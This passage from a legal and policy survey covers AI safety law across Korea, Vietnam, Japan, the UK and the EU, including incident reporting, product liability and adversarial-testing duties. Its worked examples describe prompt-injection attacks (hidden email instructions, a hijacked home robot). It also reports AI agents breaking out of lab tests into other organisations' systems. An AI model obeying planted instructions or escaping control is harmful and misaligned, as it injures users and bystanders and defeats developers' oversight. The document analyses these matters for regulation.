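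A company that operates such a system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life, and must be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must report to the ministry on how it has carried out these duties. The Act doesn't name particular attacks or set a deadline for reporting an individual incident, so an operator could describe its defences to the ministry without disclosing that someone had breached them.

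Operators of "high-impact" AI, which is defined by its use, have separate duties. The CV software would probably count as high-impact because the Act includes hiring decisions. Operators need a plan for protecting users, a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, and documentation of their safety measures. They must also make an effort to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Cooley's summary mentions no test score or attack success rate that the software would have to meet.

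Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI a legislative first. They could be the first only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models had started to apply in August 2025.

Fines can reach 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Park (2026). That is trivial for a company that can afford 10^26 operations. A company can be fined for breaching the safety duties only if the ministry orders it to correct the problem and it ignores the order.

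Even that is mostly theoretical for now, because the government has promised a grace period of at least a year for both fines and fact-finding investigations, as Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect of the grace period on fines as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The pause in investigations may matter more than the pause in such small fines, because without investigations the ministry can do little to check whether a company's reports are accurate.

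The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, so companies that want to be ready when the grace period ends have a reason to comply now. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government notice, advises American companies to assess their compliance before they launch in Korea.

### Vietnam's broad definition of an incident

The *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) of Viet Nam's National Assembly took effect on 1 March 2026 and defines a serious incident more broadly than the EU AI Act does. The definition covers any event that causes significant harm to life, health, property, cybersecurity or certain other interests, or that "poses a risk" of doing so, which includes near misses. If a driverless car in Hanoi misread a taped stop sign and crossed a busy junction without touching anyone, its operator would probably have to report it as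 a serious incident, whereas the American crash order would not require a report.

After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the AI system and notify the authorities. Businesses that deploy the system and people who use it must record the incident and report it promptly. These duties apply to every AI system the law covers, whatever its risk level.

The government set the deadlines in Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident and within five working days for other incidents, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Some companies may read the definition of a serious incident more narrowly than the law is written. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes serious incidents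 as those that cause death, property damage or significant privacy violations, which leaves out near misses. According to the guide, the online portal for companies' reports was not yet running in May.

High-risk systems face the heaviest duties before release, including a conformity assessment they must pass. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reported that Vietnam's prime minister issued a list of 46 such systems in June 2026. Mondaq's *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List Of High-Risk AI Systems* counts 31 of them in transport, including highly autonomous driving. The health entries in its summary are surgical systems and robots, so software that misreads an altered scan doesn't seem to be high-risk. The list covers six sectors, but employment isn't one of them. Many entries apply only when nobody meaningfully reviews the system's output.

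An outside body must carry out the assessment for some listed systems, while other providers may do it themselves. In May, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to do the outside assessments. Systems already in use in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and most others have until 1 March 2027.

The decree requires providers of high-risk systems to identify safety and security risks and take measures against them. Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* lists the minimum contents of this risk management, which do not explicitly include deliberate attacks. A provider could hardly assess security without considering attackers, but it would have to decide for itself how many attacks to try.

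The law is more specific about who pays after an attack. A third party that infiltrates an AI system or unlawfully interferes with it is liable for the damage. The provider or deployer shares the liability only if it was at fault for letting the attack happen. When a high-risk system causes damage without any breach of the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the provider or others.

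The taped stop sign could fall under either rule. Suppose the driverless car hits a cyclist even though its operator has met every legal requirement. If tape on a sign counts as interference with the system, the cyclist has to find the person who put it there or prove that a company was at fault. If it doesn't count, because nobody touched the car, the operator pays. Operators would therefore have a financial reason to argue that an accident was an attack, and a court would have to decide whether an adversarial example counts as interference.

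### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Most of it concerns research, infrastructure and government planning. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government measures, but the act sets no fine for refusing. When AI has infringed people's rights, the government can analyse the case and give companies guidance and advice. The act gives it no power to order a company to run a red-team test or withdraw a vulnerable model.

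In September 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body founded that February, published a voluntary red-teaming guide for companies that covers prompt injection and data poisoning attacks. Carmakers in Japan must follow UN Regulation 155, but Japan's AI act puts no comparable duty on chatbot developers.

The government reasoned that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI, and that existing laws and guidelines could handle most risks. Voluntary guidance is also easy to revise when a new attack appears. It works less well when a company doesn't want to know how vulnerable its product is, because nobody can require the company to check.

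### Testing by consent in the United Kingdom

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff have expertise that few other governments can match, and they test leading models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards, often before release.

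No statute lets the institute demand access to a model. Developers grant access by agreement and can also decide how early the testers get the model, how long they can test it and whether they get a version with its safeguards switched off. These conditions affect the results, since a team with three days will probably find fewer jailbreaks than it would with three weeks. The institute can tell a company what it has found but cannot order the company to fix the problem or delay the release.

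Under a cooperative arrangement, companies get free expert testing and may show more to testers who can't punish them. The institute can also change its methods without waiting for new legislation. But the arrangement gives the public least protection from a company that refuses to cooperate, and that company may well have the weakest safeguards.

The UK government's AI cybersecurity code of January 2025 is also voluntary. It became the basis for a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223.

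The law on self-driving cars is stricter. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Such a driver would normally recognise a stop sign with some tape on it, so this standard could push manufacturers to deal with altered signs, even though the Act doesn't list attacks to test. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

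In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it then repeatedly put off publishing a bill. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

On 7 September 2026, a UK government update on AI still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can't require ministers to introduce such a bill.

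## European cybersecurity and product-liability law for software, 2024 to 2026

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of connected products, has required companies that sell apps in the European Union to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a security flaw in one of them. This applies even to British AI companies, which can still refuse testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, makes companies pay when defective software injures someone. Both laws apply to many AI products that the AI Act doesn't treat as high-risk, though neither is mainly about AI.

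### Products that connect to a network

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software sold in the EU if their intended or foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network. These products range from smart fridges to mobile apps (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The Act excludes cars, medical devices and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, so it does not cover a car that misreads a taped stop sign or a medical device that misreads an altered scan.

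The Act covers an email assistant that people install as an app, along with any part that runs on the maker's servers and that the app needs to work. It generally does not cover an assistant that exists only as a website, although separate EU rules for cloud services may apply to the company. Many such products run on someone else's language model. According to the law firm CMS, a business that builds an AI model into its product and sells the product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, whether the model is commercial or free.

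Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly, with secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also test its security regularly and fix weaknesses throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Like Article 15 of the AI Act, these requirements don't specify how many attacks to test against or what result counts as a pass.

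Most manufacturers may assess their own products. Makers of products in some sensitive categories, including smart locks, connected toys and home virtual assistants, may do so only if they follow recognised standards or certification schemes.

The maker of an AI agent may struggle even to list its risks, because the agent can act through so many other systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends, for the AI Act, starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A manufacturer would need much the same inventory here.

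### One declaration for two laws

If the CV company sells its ranking software as a program that employers install, it will have to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act from 2 December 2027 and with the Cyber Resilience Act from 11 December. It won't have to prove its cybersecurity twice, because under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, software that meets that Act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the company's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

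Without that condition, the company could encrypt its traffic and patch its servers without ever testing its software on a CV with white letters. According to a recital, manufacturers of high-risk systems should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks when they assess risks. The company must separately show that its software is accurate and resists accidental faults. According to a recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act should repeat the rule from Article 12 to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact.

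### Reports within 24 hours

The reporting duty started early, in September 2026. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They file reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to national incident-response teams.

The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigating measure becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the fuller notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Under guidance the Commission published in July 2026, a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain that such an event has occurred, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond,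 report* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

Addleshaw Goddard (2026) point out that the reporting duty also covers products sold before September 2026, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. A company that stopped supporting a chatbot app in 2025 must therefore still report any attack on the app that it learns of.

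Fines for breaching the Act's main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The provisions on fines don't appear to be among those that took effect early, so for now a company that fails to report may face no fine under the Act.

### Whether a prompt injection is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited", and must be reported, once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission.

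A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant forward private mail fits this definition well. The assistant's inability to separate instructions from data is at least a susceptibility, the person who hid the instruction is malicious, and the owner of the mailbox never agreed. The definition doesn't require a weakness to be unusual or fixable, so it applies even if all language models share this one and nobody knows how to remove it. The non-binding recital on high-risk systems also calls data poisoning and adversarial attacks "AI specific vulnerabilities". NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, warns businesses that the 24-hour deadline applies to prompt injection. The text supports that reading, though NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in it.

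The leak could also be reportable as a severe incident, since these include events that damage a product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential.

It is less clear whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Someone who jailbreaks a model on her own computer probably owns the system and so has permission. On the developer's servers she may be breaking the terms of use, but she must also be malicious, which would exclude a researcher and presumably someone acting out of boredom. If the jailbreak only produces forbidden text, the developer can also argue that the product's data and functions are intact, so the problem is content rather than cybersecurity. That argument is much weaker if the jailbreak gives her access to other people's data.

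The Act also doesn't settle how to count such weaknesses. If every successful attack wording counts as a separate vulnerability, the maker of a popular assistant might have to send warnings every day. If they all count as instances of one general weakness, a single report might cover years of attacks.

Companies don't have to report weaknesses they find in their own tests unless there is evidence that an attacker has used them. Without such evidence, the email assistant's maker wouldn't have to report the weakness even if its red-teamers succeeded four times in five. Anyone may report a near miss voluntarily, but Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the platform won't accept voluntary reports until a later phase.

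From December 2027, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could matter more than the reporting duty. Read strictly, it could bar from the market almost every assistant that reads emails from strangers. However, the ban applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A recital allows a manufacturer that can't apply a requirement to explain why and reduce the risk in other ways, such as restricting the product to trusted environments or warning users. Authorities will probably accept this approach for prompt injection, but it isn't clear how much protection they will expect.

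### Software as a product

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older ones. The new directive explicitly includes software, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this covers cloud services too. An email assistant that exists only as a website can therefore be a product, even though the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover it. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

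Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

The directive covers only harm to individuals, and only certain kinds: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data not used for work. A family may therefore have a claim if a hijacked assistant deletes their photos. If it forwards their private mail to a stranger, the directive doesn't cover the leak itself, because the messages are not destroyed or corrupted, though data-protection law may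 help.

### A hijacked home robot

Suppose a family in an EU country buys a new robot in March 2027 to carry things around the house. The robot uses a language model to interpret images from its camera. Someone who is never found sends the family a parcel with an instruction on the label to take it to the kitchen at full speed. The robot follows the instruction, knocks over a visiting neighbour and breaks her hip.

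If the country has put the directive into national law, the neighbour can sue the robot's manufacturer even though she didn't buy the robot. If the language model was itself defective, she can also sue its supplier, and each company can be liable for the whole amount. The model's supplier can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the robot's design, for example because the manufacturer let the model control the motors without any speed limit. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

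Under Article 13, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the sender if the sender's act and a defect in the robot together caused the damage. Its liability therefore depends on whether the robot was defective. A successful attack doesn't prove a defect, since people aren't entitled to expect a product to withstand every attack. The neighbour's best argument is probably that attacks through written instructions were well known by 2027 and that a speed limit outside the model's control would have protected her even after the hijacking.

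She needs evidence for this, and most of it is in the manufacturer's files. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the robot was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- she shows that the robot breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm;
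- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It could argue that the robot followed an instruction as designed and so didn't malfunction, or that a malicious label isn't an ordinary circumstance. She can't yet rely on a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, because they don't apply until nine months after the family bought the robot. Someone who buys a robot made in 2028 could rely on such a breach.

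If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume it. The same rule applies to the causal link between the defect and her injury. The court must also presume that link if the robot was defective and her injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.

The manufacturer might present records of 300 test attacks on the robot, all of which failed. This is evidence that similar attacks would succeed at most about 1% of the time. If the manufacturer has sold 50,000 robots and each faces one such attack, a 1% success rate would mean 500 hijackings, so a court could reasonably ask why it didn't run more tests.

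The manufacturer could also try to prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is hard to make when researchers have published many similar attacks, and member states can exclude it in some circumstances. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own software or a missing safety update that it could have supplied.

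If the family had switched off updates, that wouldn't reduce the neighbour's compensation, because the family counts as another third party in her claim. But if the robot had injured the person who switched off the updates, a court could reduce his compensation for his own fault. The neighbour has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible.

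### National laws and the withdrawn AI directive

The neighbour's rights depend on national law, because a directive generally can't create duties for a private company until a member state has written it into its own legislation. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to do this. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that in June only Hungary had adopted its law, while ten states, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. Others may have adopted theirs since, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland hadn't published a draft, although its government said it would meet the deadline. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may be able to claim against the state.

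In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for people whose losses fall outside product liability. It would have made it easier to sue a company whose fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault had caused the system's output. This might have helped a qualified applicant who missed out on a job because the CV software had let through someone who cheated, since the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.

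In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally did so in the second half of the year, while it was reconsidering whether the EU regulated too much (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Consumer groups objected that victims would face different rules in each country and would often have to prove fault inside a system they couldn't examine. This objection is strongest for financial losses and discrimination, because the Product Liability Directive already provides most of what the withdrawn proposal offered for physical injuries.

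### The same injury in Britain and the United States

British law makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective physical products, such as robots. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed extending this liability to software and AI systems. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the government will decide whether to legislate after a final report expected in late 2027.

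In the United States the answer would depend mainly on state law. The neighbour could sue for negligence, but she would have to prove the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. The manufacturer would probably argue that the sender's act, not its own carelessness, caused the injury. That argument usually fails if the attack was foreseeable.

She could also claim that the design was defective. In many states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative, such as the independent speed limit, would have reduced the risk. The robot is clearly a product, but American courts are less settled on whether software sold on its own is one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed over the design of Character Technologies' chatbot app.

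The neighbour would probably get wider access to the manufacturer's records through American pre-trial discovery than she would in Europe. But in some states a jury can assign part of the fault to the missing sender, and the manufacturer then pays only its own share.

A security flaw that has injured nobody is much harder to sue over. After the Jeep demonstration of 2015, owners sued Fiat Chrysler, arguing that they had overpaid for insecure cars. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the case because the owners hadn't shown any loss.

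## European duties for the most capable general-purpose models, 2024 to 2026

The company behind an email assistant usually pays a larger developer for access to a language model. If that model is among the most capable in the world, its developer has duties of its own under Articles 51 to 55 of the EU AI Act, including an explicit duty to test the model by attacking it. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

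### Which models count

The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes this definition in *Article 55*, its annotated online copy of the provision.

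The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers estimate this figure at about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative computing power, and a recital includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If those took another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the model would be over.

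A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities, number of users and similar criteria. This partly addresses Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small models may be just as dangerous, but the Commission must first become aware of the model.

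According to a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), free open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork for ordinary general-purpose models but from none of the duties that concern systemic risk. The maker of the email assistant doesn't take on these duties by renting a model or fine-tuning it lightly. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission set the threshold for fine-tuning at a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

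### A duty to attack one's own model

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must

- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing";
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of activeMind.legal's *Article 55*;
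- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the tests they had run. Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to run adversarial tests, so a developer that runs none breaks the law even if nobody attacks its model.

The Act doesn't define adversarial testing. It sets no minimum number of attempts, no skill level for the testers and no maximum attack success rate. It refers to "standardised protocols", but few exist. A developer could try 300 published jailbreaks, record that they all failed and claim to have complied. The strongest objection to that claim is that the Act requires methods that reflect the state of the art. Researchers have long known that attacks tailored to a particular model work far better than published ones, as they did in CAISI's tests.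 A test without tailored attacks would be hard to call state of the art, but no court or regulator has yet ruled on the point.

The tests also need to cover only systemic risks. Jailbreaks that help someone build a biological weapon clearly qualify. A prompt injection, or hidden instruction, that makes one email assistant leak one mailbox does not, though the same weakness in a model behind thousands of products might. The developer could argue that prompt injection also works on weak models, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The counter-argument is that an advanced agent can do much more damage once hijacked.

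### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies much of what Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote its safety and security chapter, which was published in July 2025 and applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework that explains how it will assess systemic risks and which levels of risk it will accept. The framework must cover at least four subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Under the Code, the company sets its own limits and shows them to the AI Office. SB 1047 would have similarly banned unreasonably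 risky releases, but a court could have decided what was unreasonable.

The company then sends the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the company is acting in good faith, it can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so a model may reach the public before the AI Office has seen all the evidence.

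Under the Code, safeguards must withstand attempts to jailbreak the model or train the safeguards away. For most evaluations, the Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days. Testers should also get enough computing power and suitable access to the model, which can include a version without its safeguards. They should try as hard as a realistic attacker would. This is a better guide than a fixed number of prompts, but the company still has to decide who a realistic attacker is. Britain's AI Security Institute has to negotiate with each company for this kind of time and access.

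Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 doesn't mention outside experts, and a recital allows internal or external testing. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

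For cybersecurity, each company sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. They must include outsiders who don't work for a state and the company's own employees. Whether they also include foreign intelligence services depends on which attacks the company expects. The goal mostly concerns theft of the model's weights and offers little protection against hidden instructions. The recommended measures include isolating a model so that it can't copy out its own weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

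### Deadlines for incidents

The Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines in days. The law firm BCLP is the source for the first two deadlines in the table.

| What the model led to | First report after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
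| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The report must include a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. If a jailbreak caused the harm, the report should therefore describe it, whereas a company filing an American crash report could choose whether to mention tape on a stop sign. A near miss doesn't require its own report, but if a serious incident follows, the company should include any related pattern of near misses. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

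The law firm Latham & Watkins criticised the Code for leaving the criteria for a serious incident unclear. The Act's definition lists harms such as death and property damage, and refers to AI systems rather than models. A break-in that copies a few files might cause none of these harms but still look like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

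### What a signature is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary, and breaking it doesn't by itself lead to a fine. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, which should bring less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the Code doesn't give the formal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has breached the Act.

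Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as Tech Policy Press reported. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none of it. The other two chapters cover transparency and copyright, so xAI has made the same safety commitments as OpenAI.

Meta has the same legal duties as the others if its models pass the threshold. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and warned that the company might receive more requests for information. A company that refuses to sign therefore has more freedom in how it tests, but must persuade the Commission that its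 method is good enough.

### Models that are still in testing

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they are on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, except for "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for trials of a system's intended purpose that are meant to gather data, so an agent that accidentally breaks out of a laboratory test hardly fits the exception.

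Whether the Act covers testing matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Commission disagrees, but its officials have described its position in different ways. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said instead that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model got out and affected the EU market.

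The official's version is difficult to apply to a duty to prevent harm. Article 55 requires a developer to assess and reduce risks, which it can't do in advance if the duty begins only after the agent has escaped. The first version fits the text better, at least for a model that the company plans to sell. Article 55 covers risks that stem from "development", and the developer has to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. These provisions would have little effect if the duties began on the day of release.

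The argument is weaker for a model that a company never intends to release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around putting things on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, warned that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

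The exclusion would not help a company testing a model already on sale in the EU, and it only partly covers internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. However, the Act counts a system as put into service for the developer's own use only if that use is "in the Union". If engineers in California use an unreleased model to write their code, and nobody in Europe uses it, the Act may not apply until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then.

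### The Commission's powers

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has about 125 staff. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and employees of AI companies can report violations confidentially through an online tool.

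Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

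Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

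### August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Some accounts give 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, more than 30 companies had to explain why they had not published summaries of their training data and how they complied with copyright law. In the other, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release.

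OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the summer's break-ins before they became public, and later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin summarises.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She added that developers sometimes didn't know what their own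 agents were doing. In September a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident involving the software repository RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The same people said the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would make the dispute over testing central to any case. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. By then it had not fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules.

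Four months is a short time for such an investigation, and asking questions is the normal first step. The more serious doubt is whether the AI Office can check the answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market. Benifei also wants more money and technical staff for the office.

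More staff wouldn't solve every problem of access. In the spring of 2026, the Commission was seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. A spokesman promised to obtain it, if needed, once the enforcement powers began, according to IAPP. American export control orders nevertheless delayed the EU's testing of Mythos for months, and an EU official admitted to AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but the threat is much less useful when the company's own government has forbidden it to grant access.

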